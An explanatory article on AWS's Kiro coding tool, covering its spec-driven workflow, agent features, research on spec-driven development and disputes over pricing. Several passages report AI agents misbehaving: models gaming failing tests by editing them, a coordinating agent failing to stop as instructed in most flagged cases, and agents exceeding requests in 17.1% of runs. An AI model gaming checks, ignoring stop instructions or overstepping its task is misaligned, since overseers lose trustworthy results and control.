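# Amazon Kiro: AWS's coding tool that writes specifications before code

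## What is Kiro, and why did Amazon build it?

Kiro is a programming tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A developer describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and AI agents turn the description into a written plan and then into code. AWS released a preview on 14 July 2025 and the full product on 17 November that year. Kiro began as a desktop program and now also has versions for the terminal, the browser and the phone. AWS is retiring much of its older coding assistant in favour of Kiro.

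Most professional programmers work in an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which they write, run and test code. Marc Brooker, an AWS vice-president and engineer, divides the arrival of AI in IDEs into four stages, according to *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng). At first the AI completed code as the programmer typed. Then chat assistants wrote whole functions on request. The third stage brought agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps, editing files and running commands. In the fourth, one developer runs several agents at once. Kiro started in the third stage and has been moving into the fourth for most of the time since.

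Agents made it possible to "vibe code", or build software by repeatedly prompting an AI, with little written planning or review. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) describes the usual routine, in which the developer asks for something, looks at the result, and keeps asking for additions or repairs until they have a program.

### The problem AWS set out to solve

Nikhil Swaminathan, Kiro's product lead, and Deepak Singh, the AWS vice-president in charge of developer tools and agents, led the project. They accepted vibe coding as a way to get a prototype, and in *Introducing Kiro* they called it fun, but they saw problems when a team has to run the program for real customers and maintain it. Nobody knows what assumptions the model made while writing the code, or has a record of the decisions the developer made while steering it. Since the requirements were vague to begin with, no one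 can check whether the program meets them.

Their example was an online shop for crafts, and the prompt was "Add a review system for products". The prompt leaves open whether customers can review something they never bought, or whether shoppers can sort reviews by date. An agent that goes straight to code has to decide these things as it writes, and its decisions are then hard to find in the code. Kiro's agents first write the answers down as requirements, which the developer can correct, and then write a design and a task list. Together these documents make up the "spec", short for specification.

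The idea of a specification is old, and AWS did not present it as new. On the Kiro blog the day after the launch, Brooker defined a specification as a description of what a program should do and what needs it should meet. That definition includes bug-tracker tickets, hallway conversations and formal mathematical definitions. Singh later told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the approach copies Amazon's principal engineers, who help colleagues define a problem and break it into parts before anyone writes code.

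Swaminathan and Singh also wanted to keep teams agreed on a design, reduce the backlog of hasty code that programmers call technical debt, and preserve senior engineers' knowledge after they leave. A spec could plausibly help with the last goal because it leaves a record, but only while that record matches the code. To keep the two matched, the preview let developers ask the agent to update the spec after they had changed the program by hand.

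Amazon also had a commercial reason to build Kiro. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro coding agents highlight spec-driven development*, Jason Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy who had early access, argued that AWS had tied its developer tools so closely to its cloud and brand that programmers who were not AWS customers saw no reason to try them.

### The preview of July 2025

AWS released Kiro with almost no AWS branding. The website credited Kiro to a "small, opinionated team within AWS", and users could log in with a GitHub or Google account instead of an AWS account. When Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, asked Kiro to move its own tutorial from AWS services to Microsoft's rival cloud, Azure, it did so.

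AWS built Kiro on Code OSS, the open-source base of Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), so developers could bring over their VS Code settings and many of their plug-ins. The preview ran on macOS, Windows and Linux and was free within limits. It used two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Besides specs, Kiro offered "hooks", instructions that set an agent to work when an event occurs. For example, when a developer saves a file, an agent can update the matching tests. "Steering files" held standing instructions for the whole project.

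Other AI code editors came before Kiro. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) grouped it with Cursor and Trae, two other offshoots of VS Code, and noted that Microsoft was opening the source code of its own assistant, Copilot Chat. Andersen wrote that Cursor and another rival, Windsurf, could also work from specifications but featured them less prominently. At launch, Kiro differed mostly in how much it encouraged people to use specs. Each new project began with a choice between starting from a spec and starting from prompts.

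The more awkward comparison was with Amazon Q Developer, AWS's existing coding assistant. It already offered agents, chat and code generation, mainly through plug-ins for other companies' editors and a command-line version. An AWS spokesperson told TechTarget that Kiro was an IDE-based alternative to the command-line version. The two products overlapped for less than a year.

Analysts had doubts about Kiro. Andersen thought the lack of AWS branding would hurt it in the short term against widely used tools like GitHub Copilot. Cornwall wondered how much Kiro would help people working on existing code. If a team's requirements are already unclear, a tool that builds everything from them will make the confusion worse.

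More than 100,000 developers started using Kiro in its first five days. AWS limited how much each person could use it and put newcomers on a waiting list, with invitations from 1 August, according to the post list on the Kiro blog. Ninety days after the launch, Swaminathan announced the end of the waiting list in *The wait(list) is over, get started with Kiro today*. Hundreds of thousands of people had joined it by then. SiliconANGLE reported over 250,000 users in the first three months. These figures count people who tried Kiro while it was free, so they don't show how many stayed once AWS began to charge, a change that led to a dispute.

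### From editor to agents that work alone

When Kiro became generally available in November 2025, companies could adopt it properly. Staff could sign in with their work identity, and an administrator could manage subscriptions and pay a single bill. In *Kiro is generally available*, Swaminathan and Ilinca also announced checkpoints, which let a user roll back an agent's changes step by step, and a new kind of automatic test that compares the code with the spec.

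The same release brought Kiro to the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer* identifies this command-line version, Kiro CLI, as the former Amazon Q CLI under a new name. Users could run the agent from any terminal, with the same steering files and subscription as in the IDE. They could work from an existing spec there but not yet create one, which was a little odd given that specs were Kiro's selling point. AWS promised to add the feature shortly.

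David Yanacek, a senior AWS engineer, later told 凤凰网 that AWS built the terminal version because people rely on the agent more and make fewer decisions themselves when there is no graphical interface. Several later changes also encouraged people to leave more to the agent.

In December 2025 AWS previewed an autonomous agent. Seaman's *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent* presents it as one of a new class of agents that work independently and keep their context between jobs. Constellation Research's *AWS' Kiro launches autonomous agents for individual developers* adds that people could assign it issues from GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code. In January 2026 the IDE gained a button that runs every task in a spec. In the IDE's preview version, users had started tasks one at a time and checked each result, and the Kiro team titled its announcement of the button "the feature we refused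 to ship (until now)". Kiro Web followed in May. It runs agents on AWS's machines and needs only a browser, so jobs can continue after the developer closes their laptop.

### More models to choose from

In its first months, Kiro offered few models besides Anthropic's. By October 2025 it also had Auto, a setting that picks a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost. In April 2026 AWS added models from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (GLM-5), and in July it added OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

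By October 2026, the model menu on Kiro's home page, *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering*, had more than twenty entries, including the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K3. Usage draws on an allowance of credits, at rates that vary by model. For the same work, Qwen3 Coder Next used a twentieth as many credits as Auto, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used six times as many as Auto. Users, who once had to take what AWS provided, now decide how many credits a task is worth or leave the choice of model to Auto.

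AWS places conditions on the strongest models in Kiro. In November 2026 it began offering OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in preview to organisations on its enterprise plan only, and it runs both models only in the United States. According to the Kiro changelog, AWS also keeps all Fable 5.2 traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff may read what an automatic filter flags. That could rule out Fable 5.2 for a company with strict rules about its source code.

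### The end of Amazon Q Developer

AWS resolved the overlap between its two assistants on 30 April 2026, when its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* set 30 April 2027 as the end date for Q Developer's editor plug-ins and paid subscriptions. AWS closed new sign-ups on 15 May 2026. Q Developer remains available in AWS's web console and documentation, and in its chat apps for Slack and Microsoft Teams. AWS said it made the change because developers need an AI that takes in a whole project, including its requirements and tests, and that this requires a purpose-built environment.

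Existing customers can keep using their plug-ins until the deadline, but AWS gave them a reason to leave sooner by reserving the newest models for Kiro, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. On 29 May it also withdrew Opus 4.6 from Q Developer's paid plan.

Moving from Q Developer to Kiro involves more than a change of name. Q Developer's plug-ins worked inside editors people already used, including VS Code, Visual Studio, Eclipse and the JetBrains editors, whereas Kiro in its original form is a separate editor. Plug-in users can switch to Kiro's IDE, work in the terminal, or connect the Kiro agent to another program through an open standard, the Agent Client Protocol. By late November 2026 AWS had also announced Kiro for VS Code.

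### Kiro Crew and the announcements of late 2026

Kiro Crew, which AWS released on 4 August 2026, is a workspace for running many agents over days or weeks. Three Amazon employees started it as a side project called MeshClaw because they wanted to hand over a task, walk away, and come back to something worth reviewing. The Kiro team reported in its launch post that more than 39,000 people inside Amazon adopted it in under six months. AWS then published the source code for anyone to read and change.

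Kiro Crew has a broader scope than Kiro's existing autonomous mode, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew* (2026). Autonomous mode handles a single task within one session. Crew keeps information from earlier sessions, starts jobs on a schedule and divides work among specialised agents, whether or not the developer is online. A failed build can trigger an agent that starts with the error logs loaded. If a user corrects an agent once, for instance about which package manager to use, Crew stores the correction for later sessions.

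Later in 2026, AWS added "bots", named, long-running agents with one responsibility each. *Keep work moving*, Kiro's product page for Crew, shows a bot that monitors a project's list of reported problems and writes a weekly report.

All this requires giving software standing access to code and tools, and by then press reports had linked Kiro to an interruption of an AWS service in December 2025. Crew can confine agents to a sandbox, block listed commands, hide passwords in their output, and ask a human to approve an action. It also keeps a signed log. Outsiders can check these safeguards in the source code, which most commercial tools don't allow, but much of the protection still depends on how each user sets the permissions.

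AWS extended Crew from individuals to teams on 30 November 2026, the opening night of re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. Without a shared version, an on-call engineer could spend an afternoon tracing a fault with an agent's help, and the next person on shift would start from nothing. With Shared Kiro Crew, the whole team uses the same agents, memory and schedules, so one member's correction reaches everyone. A mistaken correction would presumably reach everyone too, so it is important that users can inspect and delete what Crew has stored.

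AWS made two related announcements that day. *AWS introduces AI-native office suite and Kiro integration for Quick* (Dotson, 2026) reports a link between Kiro and AWS's AI product for office work. *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Project C2, a separate AWS system in early access that combines language models with mathematical proof to find faults in code. 凤凰网 reported that AWS had used Project C2 to find nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems within a month.

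Competitors are also selling collaboration between agents and teams. LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026) discusses AWS's effort alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and reports that analysts and customers expect companies will have to reorganise their work to benefit. Yanacek's own setup may be an example of this. Every day one AWS agent inspects running systems for anomalies and adds what it finds to a to-do list, and a Kiro Crew bot takes the problems off the list and fixes them. Nobody has to type a prompt to start this work, whereas the developer in July 2025 typed one and approved a plan.

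## How does Kiro turn a prompt into code, and does the method help?

Kiro stores a spec as three text files, requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md, according to its documentation. In the standard workflow, the agent stops after writing each file so the developer can read and correct it. The craft-shop example from AWS's launch shows what each file contains.

### Requirements, design and tasks

Swaminathan and Singh explain that Kiro turns the prompt "Add a review system for products" into user stories about viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. A user story is one sentence about what a type of user wants and why, for example "As a shopper, I want to sort reviews by date, so that I can read recent opinions." That is too loose to test a program against, so under each story Kiro lists acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished program has to meet. It writes them in the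 Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS).

Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published EARS in 2009, after working through the airworthiness rules for a jet engine's control system. It keeps ordinary English but fixes the order of the clauses and a few keywords. WHEN introduces an event, WHILE a lasting state, WHERE an optional feature, and IF with THEN a fault or error. The required response follows SHALL. A criterion for the craft shop could read:

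> WHEN a shopper sorts a product's reviews by date, THE System SHALL list the newest review first.

An error case could read "IF a customer submits a review without a star rating, THEN THE System SHALL reject the review and ask for a rating." A developer who is happy to accept reviews without stars can see that decision and delete it. Kiro moves on to the design only when the developer tells it to.

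To produce the design, the agent reads the shop's existing code and the approved requirements. It draws diagrams of how data moves through the program and lays out the database tables. It also defines the API endpoints, which are the addresses where other parts of the software can request or submit reviews, and the TypeScript interfaces, which specify what information a review contains. Mistakes are easy to fix at this stage. If the shop wants reviews only from buyers but the design has nowhere to record a purchase, the developer can fix that with one edit. Teams that already have an architecture in mind can now also start with the design and derive the requirements from it.

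The agent then splits the design into tasks and sub-tasks, orders them by dependency, and links each one to the requirements it serves. The list for the review system includes tests, loading indicators and a layout for phones. The developer can start tasks one at a time and, after each, inspect the changed lines of code and a history of what the agent did. A newer button runs every task, which removes some of these chances to inspect the work.

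The files also help when the result is wrong. In a walk-through on the Kiro blog, Brooker had Kiro build Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. The "Auto Solve" button started a new game instead of solving the current one. Brooker added two lines to requirements.md and asked Kiro to update the code, rather than complaining in the chat. This kept the correction on file for later sessions.

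### Steering files and hooks

Steering files hold a project's standing instructions. When a developer asks Kiro to generate them, it creates product.md, structure.md and tech.md by default. In the craft shop, tech.md might contain instructions to write everything in TypeScript and use the existing database, so that developers don't have to repeat them in each spec.

Hooks deal with chores that people forget. Swaminathan and Singh wanted every new component of the shop's web pages to do only one job, a common programming rule. They described the rule in a sentence, and Kiro turned it into a hook that watches certain folders. Whenever anyone on the team adds a component, an agent checks it against the rule. Swaminathan and Singh call this enforcement, which is a bit strong, since an AI model can misjudge whether a component does too much.

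### Looking for faults in the requirements

Acceptance criteria can look fine one at a time and still be impossible to satisfy together. In Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, AWS's engineers give an example from a program for managing rental properties. One criterion required the program to remove a property's record when the owner confirmed its deletion, while another required it to keep the record for auditors and hide it from users.

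AWS later added an optional step that looks for such faults before the design stage. First, a language model rewrites vague criteria to describe observable behaviour. It also works backwards from a successful deletion to find anything that could prevent it. In the rental example, this turned five criteria into eight. The new ones cover a property that doesn't exist, an owner who cancels at the last moment, and a property with active leases, which the program must now refuse to delete. That last rule is a business decision. It may well be a good one, but a model added it, and the developer has to read the list to discover it.

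Next, the model translates each criterion into formal logic, as a statement that if some condition holds, some response must follow. Because language models don't always translate the same sentence the same way, Kiro collects several translations and passes them to a solver, a program that analyzes logical statements. The solver groups the translations that give the same result for every possible input. If nearly all fall into one group, Kiro accepts that reading. If they scatter widely, Kiro discards them, and the criterion needs rewording. If they form a few large groups, the sentence probably has more than one meaning, so Kiro works out where the two leading readings differ and asks the developer which is right. For example, it might ask whether "remove the record" means deleting the record or hiding it.

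Finally, the solver examines all the criteria together. If one rule requires a response whenever A is true and another forbids the same response whenever B is true, the solver checks whether A and B can be true at once, which would make the rules conflict. It also searches for situations that no rule covers. Each finding becomes a question with two answers: keep the requirement or change it in a stated way. The whole analysis takes minutes.

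The solver's results are only as good as the translation. People leave out what everyone knows, such as that a customer can't cancel an order before placing it, and the solver may then report a conflict that could never happen. The engineers say this missing background knowledge is the area with the most room for improvement. They also acknowledge that only the user knows what the user meant. Yet Kiro lets the developer hand the questions to another model, which saves time but leaves out the only person who could settle them.

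### Testing a rule instead of an example

Code can still fail to follow good requirements. Programmers usually check code with unit tests, each of which runs one example and compares the result with the expected one. A property-based test checks a general rule, called a property, by generating many inputs to find one that breaks it. Swaminathan and Ilinca announced these tests with an example from a parking garage. Its property is "For any sequence of parking operations, all generated ticket IDs should be unique." Kiro links the property to Requirement 1.2 of the spec and to task 3.2, writing the test.

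Suppose the agent's code numbers each ticket by counting the cars in the garage and adding one. A unit test parks two cars, gets tickets 1 and 2, and passes. But if the first car leaves before the second arrives, the count returns to zero and both cars get ticket 1. The unit test doesn't include a departure, so it passes even though the property is false.

A property-based test would generate hundreds or thousands of random sequences of arrivals and departures and check each for repeated tickets. Functions called generators produce the random values. Developers normally have to choose the generators themselves, but Kiro chooses them for the tests it writes, as AWS explains in Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*. The first failing sequence might be 60 operations long and hard to understand. The test tool then "shrinks" it, cutting operations for as long as the failure remains, until only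 three are left. Those three, in which a car enters, it leaves, and another enters, make the bug fairly obvious.

Kiro can repair the code itself or let the developer choose whether to change the code, the test or the requirement. Swaminathan and Ilinca complain that AI models often "game" a failing test by editing it. Such edits should be easier to notice when a property is visibly linked to a requirement, but a person still has to check for them.

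AWS acknowledges the limits of these tests in Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*. A pass is evidence that the code is correct, but not proof. If the garage's program starts again from 1 after ticket 9,999, random sequences of a hundred operations will never reveal the bug. A property can also be too weak, such as "every ticket has a number", which would pass even if many tickets had the same number. Rules that depend on outside services may not suit this kind of test. Kiro makes the tests optional by default and offers them only in the IDE, so a developer can complete a spec without running any.

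The test also can't show that the requirement was right. If the garage wants to reprint lost tickets under their old numbers, the uniqueness rule is wrong, and the test will fail a program that does what the garage needs.

### Is it too much process?

All these documents take time to read. In September 2025 Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, asked Kiro to fix a small bug, and it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) compares this to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut. Böckeler also tried GitHub's Spec Kit and Tessl, and doubted that the single fixed workflow in Kiro or Spec Kit would suit most real programming problems.

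Böckeler also complained about the amount of reading: "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files." (Markdown is the plain-text format of the specs.) Spec Kit was worse in this respect, and Kiro's three files were easier to follow. Böckeler also suspected that the documents give developers a false sense of control, because agents often failed to follow them. In one case, an agent using Spec Kit mistook notes about existing code for instructions and wrote the same code again. This is weaker evidence about Kiro, though any tool that steers a model with written instructions runs a similar risk. Böckeler often writes some kind of spec before using an agent, but objected to doing a lot of design up front, because small steps have historically been a better way to stay in control.

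AWS has since made the workflow less rigid. Kiro now has a separate type of spec for bugs, which begins with an analysis of the bug instead of user stories. It also has Quick Spec, which asks the developer questions first and then generates all three documents without pausing between them. These changes address the complaint about size fairly well, but the complaint about reading is harder to fix. Quick Spec still produces the same kinds of documents, and the software vendor Verdent points out in a guide that the missing pauses let developers catch a wrong assumption before it reaches the task list. Requirements analysis helps by directing the developer to a few doubtful sentences, but it adds a step to a process that Böckeler already found long.

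Böckeler also saw little sign that people kept using a Kiro spec after finishing the task it was for. AWS had intended from the start that they would, and Brooker's puzzle shows how an update should work. Whether developers make such updates depends on their habits, which researchers have since studied.

### What the studies found

The broadest study so far is *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Google. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools of this kind, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, along with 266 active public code repositories. Kiro is a small part of the study. One interviewee named it as their current tool, and 13 of the repositories used it, while OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files in the sample.

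Most practitioners reported that agents worked more reliably with specs. Some described less debugging, and others said they could hand over longer tasks. But AI models were improving over the same period, and the practitioners couldn't separate the two effects. In one of the few direct comparisons reported, a team on Reddit said its runs with specs typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and took about twice as long. After months of use the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is only one team's account, and it doesn't include time saved later if a spec prevents a misunderstanding.

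People also tended to skip specs for bugs and small changes, much as Böckeler would have advised. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82% of the specs in the repositories describe new features. Most users who hadn't built such a tool themselves read specs only in part or had another agent review them. This weakens AWS's case, which relies on developers noticing wrong assumptions. If one agent writes the requirements, the code and the tests, and nobody reads the requirements closely, the same misunderstanding can end up in all three.

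The study distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between specs and code. If the spec sets a login to expire after 30 minutes and the agent programs 60, the agent has departed from the spec. If the team later decides on 60 and nobody edits the spec, the spec has gone stale. Practitioners reported both. In the repositories, 81.5% of spec files had only one recorded change, the one that created them. This figure overstates neglect, because OpenSpec moves the file for each completed change to an archive and the count loses the earlier history. In Kiro's design, the team keeps one spec per feature up to date, so old documents don't pile up. This also means that a stale spec gives the agent false information about how the program should behave.

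Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from the developer having to work out what they want before the agent starts. If so, the plan modes in other coding tools should help about as much as Kiro's three files. They propose an experiment that would test this far better than anything now available. It would compare agents that receive a spec, agents whose developer wrote a spec but withheld it, and agents for which no spec was written.

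A smaller study, *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026), examined whether agents follow such a process. It covered nine pieces of work from seven projects, all of which Abdo and Brom had run themselves using their own workflow for Anthropic's Claude Code, not Kiro. Five of the nine pieces were books, a research dossier or a paper. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent checked for changes to files that no task had declared, and it flagged problems in 11 of 247 checks. It was instructed to stop work each time this happened, but it did so four times.

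In the four projects with surviving review reports, an AI reviewer found a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 planning documents on its first pass. Agent-written plans therefore seem to need checking, although this reviewer was also an AI model. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the work would have gone better or worse without specs.

Abdo and Brom also cite a narrower controlled experiment, in which Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, with the Chinese model GLM-4.6, on 76 pairs of scenarios. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what it was and wasn't allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement. AWS's engineers cite similar evidence from Larbi and colleagues (2025), who made clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The models' first-attempt success rate fell by 20–40%.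 Both results support the idea behind Kiro, that agents do better when people tell them plainly what they want, though a careful paragraph in a chat window might achieve the same thing.

Two other papers from 2026 add little about Kiro. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) is a guide for practitioners that describes Kiro and cites earlier studies in which specs refined by humans reduced errors in AI-written code by up to 50%, but it doesn't test any of the tools. *From Prompt to Process* (de Macedo, 2026) compares six frameworks from their documentation and leaves Kiro out because it is a closed product with its own agent. De Macedo also notes that the field has no benchmark for a complete process of this kind, which partly explains why the evidence is so limited.

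### Amazon's own figures

Amazon has far more data than any of these researchers. *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a 智东西 article carried by 凤凰网, reports figures that AWS gave at re:Invent in late 2026 for software teams in Amazon's retail business. Developers who added AI tools but otherwise worked as before became about 10–30% more productive. Teams that reorganised their work around agents had a median fourfold increase in how often they released code, and dozens of teams reached at least ten times their 2025 rate.

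The 30% figure measures the productivity of individuals, while the fourfold figure measures how often a team releases code, so the gap between them doesn't show the value of a better method. A team can release four times as often by shipping smaller pieces. The teams with the big increases had also chosen to change how they worked, so they may have been more capable or more enthusiastic to begin with.

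Even if the whole increase is real, specs are only one possible cause. The successful teams also restructured their code, gave agents more background information, set clearer goals and built tests that let agents check their own work. According to 智东西, they were slower for the first month or two, sometimes longer, while making these changes. Clear goals and checkable results are close to what a Kiro spec provides, but a team can have both without using Kiro. At the same event, AWS also advised developers to have agents build several quick prototypes, then show them to customers and throw most of the code away. This is closer to vibe coding than to agreeing on the requirements first.

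## Why did Kiro's prices, and Amazon's push to use it, draw complaints?

AWS published three price lists for Kiro between July and September 2025. The first priced use by the "interaction", the second by the vibe request and the spec request, and the third by the credit. The launch prices below come from Techzine's *AWS significantly increases the price of its Kiro development environment*, and the other prices come from AWS.

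| Date | Free plan | Paid plans, per month | Extra use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 (launch) | 50 interactions | Pro, $19: 1,000 interactions; Pro+, $39: 3,000 interactions | $0.04 per interaction |
| Mid-August 2025 | 50 vibe requests, no spec requests | Pro, $20: 225 vibe and 125 spec requests; Pro+, $40: 450 vibe and 250 spec; Power, $200: 2,250 vibe and 1,250 spec | $0.04 per vibe request, $0.20 per spec request |
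| 1 October 2025 | 50 credits | Pro, $20: 1,000 credits; Pro+, $40: 2,000; Power, $200: 10,000 | $0.04 per credit |
| October 2026 | 50 credits | As in October 2025, plus Pro Max, $100: 5,000 credits | $0.04 per credit |

Nobody paid the launch prices, because the preview was free. AWS removed the prices from its website soon after the launch, around the time it opened the waiting list.

### Why the August prices were hard to compare

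*Kiro pricing update + waitlist invites coming soon* announced the $20, $40 and $200 plans on 1 August 2025. Many developers then asked what a request was. The following week, *Understanding Kiro's pricing* explained that a vibe request was normally one chat prompt and the agent's response to it. Writing or refining a spec and running a hook also used vibe requests. Executing one task from the finished task list used one spec request.

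A developer on the $20 Pro plan who used 500 vibe requests and 500 spec requests in a month would have paid $106. In July, AWS had offered 1,000 interactions for $19. The Pro plan covered 225 vibe requests and 125 spec requests. The remaining 275 vibe requests cost $11 at 4 cents each, and the remaining 375 spec requests cost $75 at 20 cents each. The same usage would have cost $92 on Pro+.

This apparent fivefold increase is not an exact comparison, because an interaction and a request are not strictly the same thing. The launch plans counted all kinds of use together. In August, a spec request covered a whole task, which AWS expected to replace several chat prompts, while a single complicated prompt, such as "build me an API that does X", could use several vibe requests. If a vibe request was worth one interaction, each spec request on the August Pro plan had to replace about six interactions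 to match the launch offer. AWS argued, less precisely, that one spec request would "often" replace "multiple" vibe requests.

Swaminathan and VanderVeen said they had separated spec requests from vibe requests to match how people used Kiro and to make costs predictable. They also wanted the plans to encourage specs, and cited research that problems cost five to seven times more to fix during development than during planning. The prices worked against that goal, because an extra spec request cost five times as much as an extra vibe request and the free plan included no spec requests. New users got 100 bonus requests of each kind, which expired after 14 days.

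### "A wallet-wrecking tragedy"

The plans took effect in mid-August. *Kiro pricing plans are now live*, by Kaviani and Cooper, announced that AWS had moved most users to the free plan. Users then complained on GitHub and in Kiro's Discord community. Techzine reported that one user saw Kiro charge four to six vibe requests for a single prompt. It also noted that several competing tools, including AWS's own Amazon Q, were much cheaper.

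The phrase that stuck, "a wallet-wrecking tragedy", came from a headline in the technology publication The Register on 18 August. The user rntn shared the article on the forum Hacker News in a thread titled *AWS pricing for Kiro dev tool dubbed 'a wallet-wrecking tragedy'* (2025).

The most alarming estimate came from a developer, Antonio Ribeiro, who said Kiro could cost about $550 a month for light use and $1,950 for full-time use. These figures are hard to reconcile with AWS's definitions. Even if all the money went to spec requests, the more expensive kind, $550 would buy about 2,750 of them, or some 125 tasks every working day, which is too many to count as light use. Ribeiro made the estimate before AWS admitted that it was counting requests wrongly, so inflated counts may explain part of the discrepancy.

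Some developers thought the price was what AI coding costs. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter asked whether AWS was overcharging big companies or being honest about its expenses. Another replied that they had once used more than $120 worth of Anthropic's models in one day on a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription, so Kiro's price sounded real. The $120 figure is based on the prices Anthropic charges other software companies, which may differ from what the models cost to run. Still, if heavy users of rival tools were getting that much for a flat fee, those tools may have looked cheap because their owners were covering the difference.

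Only a month earlier, people had liked Kiro's price. In *KIRO by AWS Cursor Killer?*, a thread on the forum of its rival Cursor, users angry about Cursor's new prices said they were joining Kiro's waiting list, and one called Kiro's price "much better". Others liked the product itself. The newsletter Last Week in AWS suggested that Kiro might be the "adult supervision" a developer's code needed. It conceded that people could work the same way with any AI assistant, but had not yet seen anyone do so.

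### The metering bug and the refunds

On 20 August AWS told its Discord community that a bug it had introduced along with the new prices was making some tasks use several requests instead of one. It promised a fix, new limits for affected users and no charges for August. It defended the size of the plans, which it had based on how people used the preview, and attributed many of the complaints about them to the bug.

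Two days later Ijaz, in *Important Kiro pricing updates*, announced that the fix was in place. Adnan Ijaz, a product lead, said AWS had reset everyone's limits and would begin paying refunds on 25 August, including for extra requests. Ijaz also listed three miscounts that AWS had still to correct:

- Typing "Execute task X" in the chat, instead of clicking "Start task", cost an extra vibe request.
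- Starting a task that had sub-tasks cost an extra vibe request and an extra spec request.
- When the agent repeatedly failed to use one of its tools, the user paid for extra vibe requests.

A week earlier, AWS had described some of this as how the system worked. A note dated 15 August on Swaminathan and VanderVeen's post advised people to click "Start task" because typing in the chat used vibe requests. The post itself listed an extra vibe request for "coordination" whenever Kiro ran sub-tasks. If AWS was still working out which charges were mistakes, users could hardly have known.

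AWS then extended Kiro's free period. In *Use Kiro for free until September 15*, Ijaz promised to refund September's subscriptions and gave paying users 1,000 extra vibe requests and 200 extra spec requests for free. Ijaz also said AWS was considering changes to how the two kinds of request worked. AWS eventually dropped both kinds and extended the free period again, to 30 September. It therefore refunded the subscription fees it had collected under the vibe and spec plans. Customers abroad could still lose a little on currency conversion because AWS charged their cards before refunding them.

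### Credits and what they buy now

In September, Kiro replaced its two types of request with one pool of credits, as Ijaz announced in *Announcing new pricing plans and Auto, our new agent*. Kiro measures use in hundredths of a credit, so a small edit can use less than one credit, while executing a spec task typically uses more than one. An extra spec task cost 20 cents in August 2025, and extra credits now cost 4 cents each, so the task is cheaper than before if it uses fewer than five credits.

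Credits removed the penalty for choosing specs, and people no longer had to guess how many of each kind of request they would need. A task's cost was still not easy to predict, because it depends on the difficulty of the prompt and on the model. The table uses the rates listed on Kiro's home page in October 2026 for an example task that takes ten credits with Auto.

| Model | Rate compared with Auto | Credits for the task | Such tasks per 1,000 credits |
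|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.6 | 6 | about 167 |
| Auto | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.3 | 13 | about 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.4 | 44 | about 23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (enterprise preview) | 6 | 60 | about 17 |

A cheap model may need more attempts, which would reduce the saving. According to Kiro's *Pricing* page, people on the free plan can use only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run.

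Credits on the main individual plans cost 2 cents each, and extra credits cost twice that. In *Introducing Kiro Pro Max ($100/mo)*, Ramakrishnan and Ilinca announced another plan in 2026 and acknowledged that extra charges could be unpredictable and expensive. A Pro+ user who needed 5,000 credits a month had been paying $160, and Pro Max cut that to $100. AWS later stopped billing individuals for extra use at the end of the month. They now buy extra credits in advance, in packs that start at $5 for 125 credits and last a year. Prepayment addresses the fear of a surprise bill better than anything AWS did in 2025.

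A less obvious change gives companies a shared pool of credits. Each $20 seat adds 500 credits to the pool, according to Kiro's *General changelog*, while an individual Pro plan at the same price has 1,000. In AWS's example, a company with 100 seats uses 32,000 of its 50,000 credits, and nobody runs out. With separate plans, eight heavy users would have reached their limits while colleagues left credits unused. But if all 100 people needed 1,000 credits each, the pool would cover only half their work. Pooling is the only option for new company accounts, and existing customers who switch to it can't switch back.

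### Amazon recommends Kiro to its own engineers

Inside Amazon, the argument was about the choice of coding tools. In October 2025 the company labelled OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, "Do Not Use" after assessing it for about six months, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*. Amazon briefly gave Anthropic's Claude Code the same label and removed it after a reporter asked about it.

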